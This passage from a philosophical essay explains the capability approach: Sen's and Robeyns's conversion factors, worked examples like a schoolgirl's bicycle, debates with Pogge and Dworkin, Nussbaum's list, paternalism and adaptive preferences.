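| Sen's five reasons | Personal differences | The person's share of the family's income | Surroundings, social conditions, conventions, and the family's way of sharing |
| Robeyns's conversion factors | Personal | None, since resources are what the factors convert | Social and environmental |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Basic and internal | Some of the external conditions | The other external conditions |

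### Smith's linen shirt

Sen's point about conventions goes back to Adam Smith, whom he often cites, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith counted as necessities both what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it shameful to lack. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe in his day, a respectable day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have thought that only very bad conduct could make anyone so poor. Custom also required leather shoes of both sexes in England and of men in Scotland, where the poorest women could go barefoot without discredit.

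A Roman labourer and one of Smith's contemporaries might both want to appear in public without shame, but only Smith's contemporary would need a linen shirt to do so. Sen used this example in 1983 in a debate over whether poverty is absolute or relative. He argued that it can be both, because the same ability may require very different goods in different societies.

The judge should therefore record the custom as well as the shirt. A charity could give the labourer a shirt, or the custom could change so that he no longer needed one. An inventory of his clothes would not show the second possibility. It would also not show how a person can lose an ability while keeping everything they own. If most families in a village buy cars and start shopping in town, the village shop may close. A family without a car owns as much as before, but can no longer easily buy food.

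### Entries that are hard to place

*Literacy* is a characteristic, since a woman who can read takes the skill with her wherever she goes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating "human capital", which includes such skills, as an intangible resource, because people use it to get other things. Either choice can work if the judge applies it consistently and doesn't count a woman's inability to read as both a missing characteristic and a missing resource. A son who reads her letters aloud is a resource, and the language of public notices is part of her environment. The environment also affects how hard it is to learn to read. Nussbaum notes that where custom discourages girls from studying, teaching women to read usually takes more resources than teaching men.

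*A wheelchair* is a resource, though its user may think of it almost as part of their body, because an airline can break it and an insurer can refuse to replace it. If the judge wrote only "can get about" under characteristics, readers wouldn't know about that risk. The impairment is a characteristic, and ramps are part of the environment. Robeyns imagines a society where everyone who can't walk has a right to a wheelchair, the streets and buses accommodate it, and passers-by routinely help. The same impairment restricts people far less there.

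*A legal right* belongs to the environment, because a law normally covers everyone in the same position. Rawls would have classed it differently, since his primary goods include both rights and income. What the right provides to a particular person, such as a disability payment or a court interpreter, becomes a resource only when that person receives it. Listing the payment as a resource as soon as parliament votes for it would count money the person does not yet have.

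A supportive family belongs under all three components. The money and childcare that relatives give are resources, what they expect of a daughter is part of her environment, and the confidence she gained by growing up among them is a personal characteristic. William Jackson, in *Capabilities, Culture and Social Structure*, argues that Sen's theory makes too little room for the personal relations and institutional roles on which people's capabilities depend. He would divide capabilities into individual, social and structural capacities. His "social" heading is a useful reminder to ask about particular people, such as a mother-in-law, because someone assessing her liberty may overlook them if they think of the environment as roads and laws.

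*Information* can move from one component to another as it reaches a person. A rule that bus companies must publish their timetables is part of the environment, a timetable that Leila can consult is a resource, and the times she has memorized are a personal characteristic, because they are part of her knowledge.

Accessible resources are those a person can obtain and use. A printed timetable should count as accessible to someone who can't read if she can get hold of it and nobody stops her from using it. If we excluded resources that a person lacks the skill to use, Leila's inventory would list no bicycle, and we wouldn't see that a few lessons might be all she needs.

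### Choosing the period

The list should also state its date and the period it covers. If the job at the dairy began tomorrow, Leila's inability to ride a bicycle would be as fixed as her height. It begins next month, so her cousin could teach her by then. Over a year, she might also save enough to buy her own bicycle, and the district might raise the road.

A longer period usually makes the list longer, because it must also include what the person would need in order to change. Take a woman who can't read the safety instructions at work. For this week, the judge only needs to record that she can't read and whether anyone will explain the instructions to her. For the coming year, the judge also has to find out whether she can reach and afford a class, whether someone would look after her children in the evenings, and whether her employer would let her leave on time. If the answer to all of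 these is no, she is permitted to learn to read but isn't able to.

Characteristics that seem permanent may result from earlier shortages. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, cites a 1999 United Nations report that two in five children in developing countries were stunted. Someone who went hungry at three may be weaker at thirty, and a good diet at thirty will not fully repair the damage. An inventory of the adult's current resources would show enough food but not the childhood hunger that caused the weakness.

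The period should fit the decision. A voter needs to reach the polls on a particular day, while a council planning a school can plan decades ahead. Anyone comparing two people should use the same period for both, because a person looks more capable with a year to prepare than with a week.

### Whether resources would be enough

Some philosophers think that a good enough account of resources, together with just institutions, makes it unnecessary to look separately at people's characteristics. Pogge adds that doing so can be demeaning.

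The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also counted health and talent as resources. He called them personal resources, and called things that people can own and transfer impersonal resources. According to Matthew Clayton's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin considered impersonal resources equal when nobody would prefer somebody else's bundle. Personal resources can't be divided this way, so he imagined people buying insurance against disability without knowing their own risk, and proposed that society compensate disabled people at the level of coverage most people would have chosen. Dworkin concluded that Sen's approach offered no real alternative to his own.

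This would make a separate heading unnecessary, but it would still require looking at the person, since nobody can pay compensation for blindness without finding out who is blind. The size of the payment also doesn't show what people can do with it. Two people who lose the use of their legs might receive the same sum, but the one who lives in a flat town with ramps can get around more easily than the one who lives in a town full of stairs.

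In *Capabilities, Resources and Systematic Injustice*, Jude Browne and Stears defend Dworkin, replying that his theory can also deal with social surroundings. They develop his "principle of independence", which protects people's shares of resources from the effects of other people's prejudice, and argue that it reveals inequalities between men and women that the capability approach misses. If they are right, Dworkin's theory covers characteristics, resources and at least part of the environment, though in different terms.

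Pogge takes a stricter view. He counts only resources outside the person, and argues that a careful comparison of these can account for nearly all of Sen's five reasons. The comparison can use each person's share instead of the household's where families share unequally, and relative income where it is shameful to be much poorer than one's neighbours. It can also count safety from crime as a good. For climate, Pogge compares someone who sells fast food in San Diego for $900 a month with someone who does the same work in Alaska for $910. The worker in Alaska is worse off because warm clothes and heating cost more than the extra ten dollars, so one should subtract those costs. He admits that Rawls and others who compare people by resources had neglected this.

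Pogge thinks a resource-based view can account for many personal differences too. Everyone was once a baby and most people grow old, so one can compare what people receive over whole lives and allow for the needs of each age. Many disabilities result from poverty, pollution or traffic, and a society that caused them owes compensation. He believes his view gives a stronger reason to help in these cases than the capability approach does, because it treats the disability as a wrong to put right and not simply as a need. Sen agrees that an adequate theory of justice can't ignore whether someone lost an ability through another person's act or through illness, even when the loss is the same.

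The remaining differences are those that society had no part in causing, such as most blindness from birth. For these, Pogge looks for bias in institutions. A city whose traffic lights give only visible signals treats blind people worse than others, and it could make up for this by providing free guide dogs. If the lights also make a sound, justice may not require the dogs. He grants that blind people might still get around less well than sighted people.

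The Dutch philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, in *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, replies that Pogge can't identify the bias without considering what blind people can do. As a set of wires and bulbs, a traffic light is as available to them as to anyone. It is unfair only because they can't use it to cross the road safely, and that depends on both the person and the light.

Oosterlaken pressed Pogge on a second case, in which a village must choose between a nourishing but dull crop and a delicious but much less nourishing one for its shared land. If the villagers plant the delicious crop, a man with a fast metabolism will go undernourished on an equal share of the harvest, however hard he works. Pogge had held that justice doesn't require compensating people for a fast metabolism, but he agreed that the man's metabolism would matter here, because the village would have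 chosen a crop that suited most people's bodies and not his. The villagers would need to know something about the man's body to recognize this. Oosterlaken's argument therefore refutes the claim that one can judge institutions without looking at the people who use them.

Pogge can accept this and keep his theory. J. Paul Kelleher (2013) points out in *Capabilities versus Resources* that people on Pogge's side of the debate can admit that a disabled person is at a disadvantage and still deny that justice requires anyone to remove it. They may say that others have a duty of humanity or solidarity to help. Kelleher thinks capability theorists have often failed to answer this, because they say what people are entitled to before showing that others can reasonably be made to provide it. But this dispute is about what people owe each other, and both sides need to know what the disabled person can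 do.

Pogge also objects to how the capability approach makes people describe themselves. We can enjoy human variety, he argues, as long as we don't rank people as better or worse endowed overall. Someone may have a poor memory and a fine singing voice, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. But to claim extra resources under the capability approach, he says, a disabled person must declare they are worse endowed overall than others, and society must officially agree. Many disability groups reject that description.

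In *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (2012), Elizabeth Anderson defends the approach against this charge. Oosterlaken reports her answer that merely lacking some natural gift gives nobody a claim, because claims depend on whether people can do the things that matter, given their surroundings. A blind woman can say that she can't cross the road safely at a silent traffic light without saying anything about her worth or her other talents.

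That is a good answer to Pogge's argument, but officials can still humiliate people with the questions they ask. They have less reason to when they make an inventory for one ability, since it doesn't require an overall ranking. The judge can write "can't see the signal, and the signal makes no sound", which is more useful than "severely disabled" because it shows what somebody could change. Some entries won't point to a remedy in the environment. A man with chronic back pain may be unable to sit through a two-hour meeting, whatever the building, the chair or his colleagues' attitudes. If the judge left out his pain to spare his feelings, people reading the inventory would think he could attend.

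## Working out the capability set

Leila's inventory shows what her journey to the dairy depends on. From an inventory like this, the judge can work out a person's capability set using the model Sen set out in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The model needs little mathematics and helps the judge keep track of how goods become things a person can do.

### Sen's model

*Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) begins its account of the model with x, a list of the goods a person has, such as one bicycle and ten kilos of maize. People want goods for their properties. A bicycle carries its rider faster than walking, and maize contains calories and will grow if planted. Sen took this idea from the economists W. M. Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster, and wrote c(x) for the properties of the goods in x. These properties are the same whoever owns the goods.

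What someone gets out of these properties depends on how she uses them. She can eat the maize, plant it or serve it to guests. Sen calls each way of using goods a "utilization function", f, which is a rule that turns the properties of her goods into b, the list of functionings she achieves:

b = f(c(x))

A person chooses f, a way of using goods, from F, the set of ways open to her. Two people with the same goods may have different sets F. If both have a bicycle but one of them can't ride, her set contains no f that lets her cycle to work.

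To find the capability set, one first holds the goods fixed and goes through every f in F, which gives everything the person could do with what she has now. But she could also sell the maize and buy something else, so one repeats this for every bundle of goods she could obtain, a set Sen calls X. Her capability set, Q, contains all the resulting lists b.

### London and Heidari's version

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapted Sen's model in order to judge whether AI systems benefit the people they affect. Their main formula is:

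b = f(x; s, c)

Here s stands for the society the person lives in and c for her own characteristics. The properties of goods no longer have a symbol. Basu and López-Calva point out that one can omit them, because they don't vary from person to person and f can map goods directly to functionings. So c has a different meaning in each version.

| Symbol | Sen | London and Heidari |
|---|---|---|
| x | The goods a person has | Her goods and other resources, including information |
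| X | Every bundle of goods she could obtain | Every bundle of resources she could obtain |
| c | The properties of goods | Her personal characteristics |
| s | Not used | The conditions of her society |
| f | One way of using goods | One way of using resources |
| F | All the ways open to her | All the ways open to her |
| b | The functionings she achieves | The functionings she achieves |
| Q | Every b she can reach by some f and some x | The same, given s and c |

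From here on, c means the person's characteristics. London and Heidari define the capability set as follows:

Q = {b in B : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X}

B is the set of all combinations of functionings that could matter to some plausible plan of life. A combination belongs to Q if the person can achieve it through at least one use of at least one bundle of resources available to her.

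The semicolon in the formula separates x, which a person can choose, from s and c, which she can't. An older woman with strong legs can live safely in her two-storey house. If her legs weaken, c changes, and living there safely may drop out of Q even though the house is the same. Over a longer period, people can change both s and c, for instance c by learning to ride and s by joining a protest or moving to another town.

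London and Heidari added s because how much people can do with their resources depends on where they live. To read books of her choice, a woman who owns few needs to know the language, see the page and be able to get to a library. There also has to be a library near enough, and no custom that keeps her out of it. In Sen's notation, a custom against women travelling and an injured leg would both remove from F some ways of using goods. Separate symbols make it easier to see what somebody could change. London and Heidari's examples of s are roads, buses, libraries and social norms. Hills and climate have no symbol of their own, so the judge should take s to mean the whole environment.

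None of these writers expects anyone to fill in the symbols and compute an answer. London and Heidari say they don't intend people to automate the model. Gilardone (2016), in *Amartya Sen*, quotes Sen as saying in a conversation, "I do not propose a formula; I am pointing to a certain space." The formula is still useful as a reminder of what to look for, and a small example can show how its parts work together.

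### A girl, a school and a bicycle

The following example is invented, though governments have given schoolgirls bicycles for similar reasons. A girl has 12 hours a day for school, travel and household chores. School takes 6 hours and chores take 4. The school is 6 kilometres away, so the round trip is 12 kilometres. She walks at 4 kilometres an hour and would cycle at 12.

| Way of travelling | Travel | School | Chores | Total |
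|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| Cycling | 1 hour | 6 hours | 4 hours | 11 hours |

If she can only walk, her capability set contains going to school without finishing the chores, doing the chores without going to school, and doing neither. Going to school and finishing the chores would take an hour more than she has. If she can cycle, she can do both and has an hour left over.

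To cycle, she needs a bicycle (part of x), the skill to ride it (part of c), and permission to ride (part of s), which her parents and neighbours might refuse to a girl. Suppose she has all three, and then take them away one at a time:

| What is missing | Fastest way to school | Total | Can she combine school and chores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cycling | 11 hours | Yes |
| The skill to ride | Walking | 13 hours | No |
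| The bicycle | Walking | 13 hours | No |
| Permission to ride | Walking | 13 hours | No |

In every row she has the formal liberty to walk to school.

To combine school and chores, the girl needs a bicycle, the ability to ride it and permission to do so. If any one of these is missing, she can't combine them, so one can't judge her situation by adding up what she has. An official who gave a point for each would score her at two out of three if she had a bicycle and could ride but wasn't allowed to, yet she would be no more able to combine school and chores than a girl who scored zero. It also makes no sense to say that the bicycle provides a third of her ability, because without it she loses the whole option.

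An improvement can also make no difference until it reaches a certain size. School and chores leave her 2 hours for travel, so she has to average at least 6 kilometres an hour. A rough road that slowed her to 8 would add half an hour to her travel, but she could still do everything. If mud slowed her to 5, school, chores and travel would take 12 hours and 24 minutes. That is 24 minutes too long, so she would be unable to fit everything in, just as if she walked.

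A missing component limits the others only if there is no way to do without it. If an older brother carried her on the back of the bicycle, she wouldn't need to know how to ride. If the village put in a tap that saved her an hour of fetching water, she could walk to school and still finish on time, so she wouldn't need a bicycle. This is why the definition of Q refers to *some* f and *some* x. A way of reaching school works only if all its conditions hold, but she needs only one way that works. Before deciding that an option is closed, the judge should look for other ways of reaching it.

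So far each option has been either in the set or out of it, which is too simple if the road floods one day in five. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns suggests recording how robust a capability is, meaning how likely a person would be to succeed if they tried. In her example, a man and a woman are equally talented and both want a successful career. The woman may have a real chance, but biases against women make it smaller than his. For the schoolgirl, the judge could write "can combine school and chores on four days in five".

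### Checking abilities in combination

If a survey asked the girl separately whether she was able to go to school and whether she was able to do her chores, she could truthfully answer yes to both questions before and after she got the bicycle. The survey would show no improvement, although she had gained the most important option in her set, which was to do both.

A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or care for the children, but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this choice may be tragic, because both options meet basic needs and fulfil basic moral duties. A free nursery would let the parent do both without making them any better at either. London and Heidari use the same idea in one of their moral conditions, which depends on whether a person can reach all the basic minimums at once.

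Nobody can check every combination of abilities, since even twenty abilities that a person either exercises or doesn't give more than a million. But most abilities don't conflict. Conflicts arise where two abilities use up the same limited thing, such as hours, money or strength, or require someone to be in two places at once. A tenant with 100 a month to spend can afford a flat in a safe street for 70 or her medicine for 50, but not both. The judge can look for conflicts by writing down how much time and money each ability takes and adding up the ones the person would want to combine.

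### When other people's choices matter

Suppose the girl has a sister and the family has one bicycle, which carries one person. Each sister could combine school and chores as long as the other stayed at home. Working out their capability sets separately would wrongly suggest that both could do so at once. Robeyns describes a similar case in which two spouses have small children and each could take a demanding job only if the other didn't.

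In 1987 the economist Kaushik Basu objected to capability sets because what one person can have depends on what others choose. Basu and López-Calva develop the objection with a market of two people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ann has ten loaves, Ben has ten fish, and one loaf trades for one fish. Each person's budget allows any mixture of ten items. They trade, and each ends up with five loaves and five fish. But Ann can't keep all ten loaves if Ben takes five, even though her budget allows it. Basu and López-Calva call her belief that she could choose freely within her budget "in a sense, illusory".

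They add that one could then make people look freer without changing anything that matters. Suppose somebody lets Ben take ten loaves and one fish, which he couldn't afford before. He prefers five of each, so he keeps choosing that, and Ann's life stays the same too. Ben's set has grown, but only by an option he could take if Ann went without bread.

Yet it would be wrong to count only what everybody could do at once. Basu and López-Calva describe a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs. Most people prefer to stand, and one chair stays empty all evening. It seems right to say that every guest is free to sit, though they couldn't all do so together. They contrast this with a train compartment that has ten seats and a hundred ticket holders, where one seat stays empty only because everyone is too polite to take it. They think it would be wrong to say that all these passengers are free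 to sit.

An observer would see the same thing in both places, so the difference must lie in what the other people want. A guest who gets tired can count on finding a chair, but a passenger can count on one only while the others, many of whom would like to sit, hold back. I think that any single passenger could take the seat if willing to seem rude, but that this ability is much less secure than the guest's.

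G. A. Cohen used a starker example in 1983. Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them can pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door then shuts for good. As long as nobody has left, each of the ten is free to go, but they are not free to go together, because each can leave only if the others don't. Treating their options as independent would give 1,024 combinations of people staying and leaving. Only 11 are possible, one in which nobody leaves and ten in which exactly one person does. Cohen was writing about workers in Britain, some of whom could escape wage labour by opening a small shop. He thought that any one of them might be free to do so, but that there wasn't room for many.

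The right description of what people can do depends on the question. Someone advising one girl on whether she could attend school can take other people's likely behaviour as given. A council that plans to give sixty girls bicycles has to consider them together. If the school has only twenty free places, any one of the girls could attend, but forty of them would have to stay away.

Game theorists avoid the difficulty by listing what each person can try to do, which doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Everyone in Cohen's room, for example, can try to get the key. But a capability is an ability to achieve something, so the list would also have to show which attempts would succeed, given what the others do.

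Basu and López-Calva conclude that interdependence makes capabilities much harder to use in judging whole societies, and that we may have to judge them by what people actually achieve instead. This may be the only practical approach when the evidence is thin, but it loses a great deal of information about what people could have done. If nobody tries to leave Cohen's room, a record of what people did would be the same whether the door was locked, open to one person or open to all.

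People can also lose an option because of other people's good fortune. Basu and López-Calva show this with a simplified version of a model that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1995. In the model, a bicycle lets workers reach better-paid jobs in the next village. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that workers' monthly earnings are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and that a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half and costs 10 a month to supply. Even the poorest worker would gain 20, so supplying everybody is worthwhile. If many sellers compete, the price falls to 10 and everybody gets a bicycle.

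A single seller who has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at 30. Workers who earn less than 60 would gain less than that, so a third of the village goes without. Now let the highest earnings rise to 120, with everyone still spread evenly. The most profitable price becomes 35, and anyone who earns between 60 and 70 has to give up cycling to the next village. A worker on 65 is as fit and skilled as before and has the same wage. Only other people's incomes have changed. (The result does depend on inequality. If earnings ran only from 40 to 50, the seller would do best to charge 20 and supply everybody.)

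Other people can also enlarge a person's set. Basu and James Foster proposed in 1998 that a person who can't read is less deprived if somebody else in the household can. Robeyns mentions vaccination against measles or polio, where a child's protection depends partly on whether enough other parents have had their children vaccinated. The judge therefore needs to know what those parents have done as well as what they could do.

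### What people can do only as a group

Some critics think the capability approach is too individualistic to deal with such cases properly. In 2002 Séverine Deneulin and Frances Stewart wrote that it leads people to believe in autonomous individuals whose choices are somehow independent of the society they live in. Others have proposed adding "collective capabilities", which people can have only through a group. Solava Ibrahim, for example, has studied self-help groups through which poor people try to escape poverty, and Michael Murphy argues that an indigenous people's political self-determination is a collective capability.

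Robeyns replies that "individualism" can refer to several different claims. One is the ethical claim that only individual people matter in the end. Another is that a society is nothing more than individuals and their properties, and a third is that one can explain everything social in terms of individuals. The capability approach includes the ethical claim but doesn't depend on the other two. Robeyns imagines Jaap and Joseph, who are equally fit and own the same kind of bicycle. Only Jaap can get about safely, because his town has cycle lanes and less crime. Explaining this difference requires describing the two towns.

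Stewart also argued that understanding violent conflict requires looking at the capabilities of groups, which she defined as the average of their members' capabilities. Robeyns answers that researchers already compare the averages of women and men, or of people with and without disabilities. She accepts that one might want them to spend more time explaining these inequalities and less time measuring them, but they could do that without changing the approach.

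Robeyns does accept the term "collective capability" for abilities that a group has to act together to secure. She would include the right to vote, since no woman could have obtained it alone and women's movements had to campaign for it. Learning a foreign language doesn't qualify, because it takes a teacher, or at least books and recordings, but no collective action. Even with the vote, the people who gain the ability are individual women, so she counts collective capabilities as a special kind of personal capability. She also warns against applying the label to every social influence. For example, a custom that stops girls from riding affects what they can do, but it isn't itself a capability.

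Ibrahim uses the term more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she would include friendship and political speech, because nobody can have a friend or a political discussion alone. Sen prefers to call an ability that depends on others in this way a "socially dependent individual capability". I find Robeyns's narrower use more helpful, because it identifies cases where asking each person separately what she can do would give the wrong answer.

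The answer would be wrong because London and Heidari's formula treats s as fixed when a person chooses. That is reasonable for one person on one day, since a mother who would like her daughter to cycle to school can't change the village's opinion of girls on bicycles by herself. If she lets her daughter ride, the neighbours may jeer at both of them. But if thirty families let their daughters ride in the same week, the custom against it might not survive. No mother has this option on her own, so it would not appear in any of their capability sets. To find it, the judge has to ask how many families would join in, whether they could trust one another to go through with it, and what would happen to the first girl on the road if the others stayed at home.

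## Choosing which abilities count and comparing two sets

A bicycle lets the schoolgirl combine school with her chores, race her friends downhill, or snatch a handbag and get away. All of these belong to her capability set, since she could do any of them if she chose. To judge how much the bicycle has improved her life, someone has to decide which of her new abilities matter. They also need a way to compare her current set with her earlier one, or with another girl's.

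### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum begins with the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and works out what people must be able to do to live one. Her list has ten entries:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being healthy, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having a choice in sex and reproduction.
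4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of speech and religion.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without a life so full of fear that these never develop.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, caring about them, and having their respect as an equal.
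8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

In her view, a society isn't fully just, however rich it is, unless it guarantees all ten to every citizen up to some threshold. It also may not neglect one to promote the rest. She expects to revise the list and words it in general terms so that each country's citizens, legislators and courts can settle the details. A right to free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive in the United States.

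The schoolgirl's lessons fall under the list's category of senses, imagination and thought, and racing her friends falls under play, but stealing handbags doesn't fit any category. The list doesn't specify how much schooling is enough, so "an adequate education" could mean four years or twelve.

Nussbaum thinks Sen needs a list of this kind because he often writes as if freedom in general were the goal. She points out that freedoms conflict. If rich people are free to give large sums to political campaigns, other people's votes are worth less, and if firms are free to pollute, nobody nearby is free to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are also trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Asking what people would pay for a freedom doesn't show how important it is. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote,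 but Nussbaum counts voting, and not riding without a helmet, as a basic entitlement.

At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum answered that some freedoms are inherently unjust, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment. Her argument is stronger, because that freedom has no harmless use, unlike physical strength.

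Her examples prove that anyone who wants to promote freedom must rule some freedoms out, but not that they need a list drawn up beforehand to do so. Sen has another way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would say that his approach already involves judging what people's options are worth, because it concerns their ability to live lives they have reason to value. The two therefore disagree about who should do the judging.

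### Sen's case for public discussion

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explains why he won't provide a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. People assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to deciding what human rights there are, and each purpose needs its own selection. Our understanding also improves, and a permanent list could not reflect what we learn. Above all, he thinks the public should decide through discussion which capabilities matter and how much, which they cannot do if a theorist settles the list alone.

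Sen doesn't object to lists as such, and he has selected particular capabilities for his own research. Robeyns thinks much of the argument between him and Nussbaum arose because people didn't distinguish the capability approach in general from particular theories that use it. No list could serve every purpose, but a theory of what governments owe their citizens needs one. That still leaves open whether a philosopher or the citizens should write it.

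Nussbaum objects to leaving the choice to the public because many societies have thought it just to treat women as second-class citizens. Girls have a claim to an education even if their country denies it. Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists were right before most people agreed with them. Nussbaum would use her list to persuade other countries, and would allow sanctions or military force only in response to grave crimes against humanity.

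Discussion may not be as neutral a method as Sen hopes. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen is committed to a form of perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sen assumes, without having reached this conclusion through discussion, that it is valuable for people to examine their beliefs together. He must therefore also assume that the abilities people need to take part are valuable. Someone who thinks that tradition or a religious authority should decide how people live would reject his method.

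Jansson is still sympathetic to the method despite this objection. A village meeting from which men exclude women can't fairly decide whether being able to speak at meetings matters, so a few abilities have to be on the list before the discussion begins. People can add others later. Elizabeth Anderson's theory of justice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, could supply the first few. She holds that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. These include a good deal of health, education and economic fairness.

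A researcher who has to choose a list for a particular study can follow rules that Robeyns proposed in 2003. The researcher should:

- write the list down, so that others can dispute it;
- explain and defend how they arrived at it;
- pitch it at a level of detail that suits its purpose;
- draw up an ideal list before cutting it to fit the available data and money;
- include everything important, without entries that are really parts of other entries.

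The most useful of these rules is to draw up the ideal list first. If a researcher starts from an existing survey that has no questions about friendship, readers are unlikely to notice the omission. If they can compare the ideal list with the one actually used, they can see what the researcher left out.

Asking people also reveals things an outsider wouldn't think of. Sabina Alkire, who studies poverty, asked people affected by aid projects in Pakistan what they valued about the projects. Even the very poor valued religion and taking part in social life as well as material gains, which an evaluation that recorded only income would have missed.

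### Why Robeyns counts bad abilities

Sen usually defines capabilities as abilities that people have reason to value. By that definition, a violent husband's ability to beat his wife and get away with it isn't a capability. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns argues for a neutral definition, under which any real opportunity to do or be something is a capability, whether it is good, bad or trivial. Two researchers may agree to look at what people can do but disagree about which of those things are good, so each decision needs its own defence.

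Whether the definition covers all abilities or only valuable ones affects what researchers record. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a study of domestic violence would have to find out whether husbands are able to be violent. A researcher who recorded only valuable abilities would leave out this ability, though it is the one that most affects the wives.

Other abilities are hard to classify as good or bad. If an employer forbids staff to read their email in the evening, it may be taking away a valuable ability or protecting them from pressure to work all the time. Caring for a child can be a joy for a few hours a day and a burden for sixteen, particularly when a woman does it because nobody else will. One could avoid this problem by defining the ability more narrowly, as being able to give care while having a real option not to. Robeyns points out that an interviewer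 could find out who has that option, but that researchers usually can't tell from large surveys.

Sen's phrase "reason to value" is also ambiguous. The Stanford entry reports three readings that Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish. Suppose a girl has always been told that school is wasted on girls, and believes it. On the first reading, she has reason to value school only if she has concluded that it is valuable. On the second, she has reason to value it if she would do so after proper reflection or discussion. On the third, she has reason to value it simply because it is valuable, whatever she thinks. People who disagree about these readings can still record the same facts if they use a neutral definition.

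The value-laden definition does little harm in research on severe poverty, where almost everyone agrees that hunger and disease are bad. The neutral definition is safer for judging a technology, because a device may increase both good and bad abilities. For example, a woman can use a cheap camera to record her landlord's threats, but her landlord can also use one to watch her door.

### Whether choosing for people is paternalistic

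Anyone who decides which abilities matter may seem to be telling other people how to live. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) defines a capability approach as paternalistic to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. By this definition, a government can make sure that everyone is able to vote without being paternalistic, but it becomes paternalistic if it makes them vote.

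Nussbaum's defence is that she asks governments to provide capabilities, which people need not use. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States, believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everybody's right to vote. They would feel violated if the law made them vote. Similarly, a woman who thinks women should live in seclusion can endorse the ten capabilities for all women while using few of them herself. Nussbaum adds that a short list treats such people with more respect than general praise of freedom does. John Stuart Mill's view that a good life must be one people choose for themselves implies that somebody who submits to a strict religion is living badly, but Nussbaum's list doesn't imply this.

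Her defence has exceptions. Claassen reviewed Nussbaum's statements about when governments should promote functionings, and found five kinds of case that a capability theory can hardly avoid. Children are an obvious one. If a state gave seven-year-olds the opportunity to learn to read but let them decide whether to take it, many would grow up unable to read. People with advanced dementia need somebody to make sure they eat. In both cases the person isn't able to make the choice that a capability is supposed to leave open.

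Carter (2014) argues in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* that two aims of capability theorists conflict. They emphasize capabilities to avoid paternalism, but their wish to avoid fetishism, Sen's word for valuing a means as if it were the end, leads them back to functionings, since an ability to read would be pointless if reading were worth nothing. But if an ability matters only because the corresponding functioning is good, whoever chooses the abilities has already decided what is good for people. A council that pays for a library and not for a skate park has made such a decision, even if it forces nobody to read.

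Carter thinks that removing all trace of paternalism requires recognizing that freedom also has value apart from the worth of any particular option. People's purposes change, and nobody can predict which options they will want, which is a good reason to give some weight to options that nobody has asked for. But the content of options has to matter too, because otherwise there would be no reason to rank the right to vote above riding a unicycle.

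### When people stop wanting what they can't have

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to describe how people give up a wish, without noticing, because wanting something out of reach is painful. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Sen had such people in mind when he objected to measuring how well off people are by how satisfied they feel.

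Looking at capabilities avoids part of the problem, because a person's inability to read counts even if they are content. But Robeyns describes two other ways adaptation can mislead the judge. If the public chooses the list, people may leave off whatever they have given up hoping for. And when an option becomes available, they may not take it up, and the judge may attribute this to free choice. Suppose a district that had never let women attend college opens its colleges to them, and few apply. The judge could report that the women have the capability and don't want to use it, when they still assume college isn't for them.

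There is some evidence that this happens. Tania Burchardt, a British social policy researcher, used a survey that follows people born in Britain in 1970. She found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. The data don't show why each teenager chose as they did. Some may have left because their families needed a wage, and so been less able to stay than the figures suggested. In a 2009 review of research on poor countries, David Clark found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt in this way, and thought the evidence hard to interpret.

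Khader has proposed a stricter test than Elster's. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if we think they would not have formed it in better conditions. She also warns against three mistakes that outsiders make:

- They blame a person's psychology for what is really an obstacle. A woman may not apply for work in town because no bus would get her home.
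- They overlook a trade-off. A mother who eats little may be saving food for her children, and may know perfectly well that she is hungry.
- They fail to recognize a good life in a culture or class they don't know.

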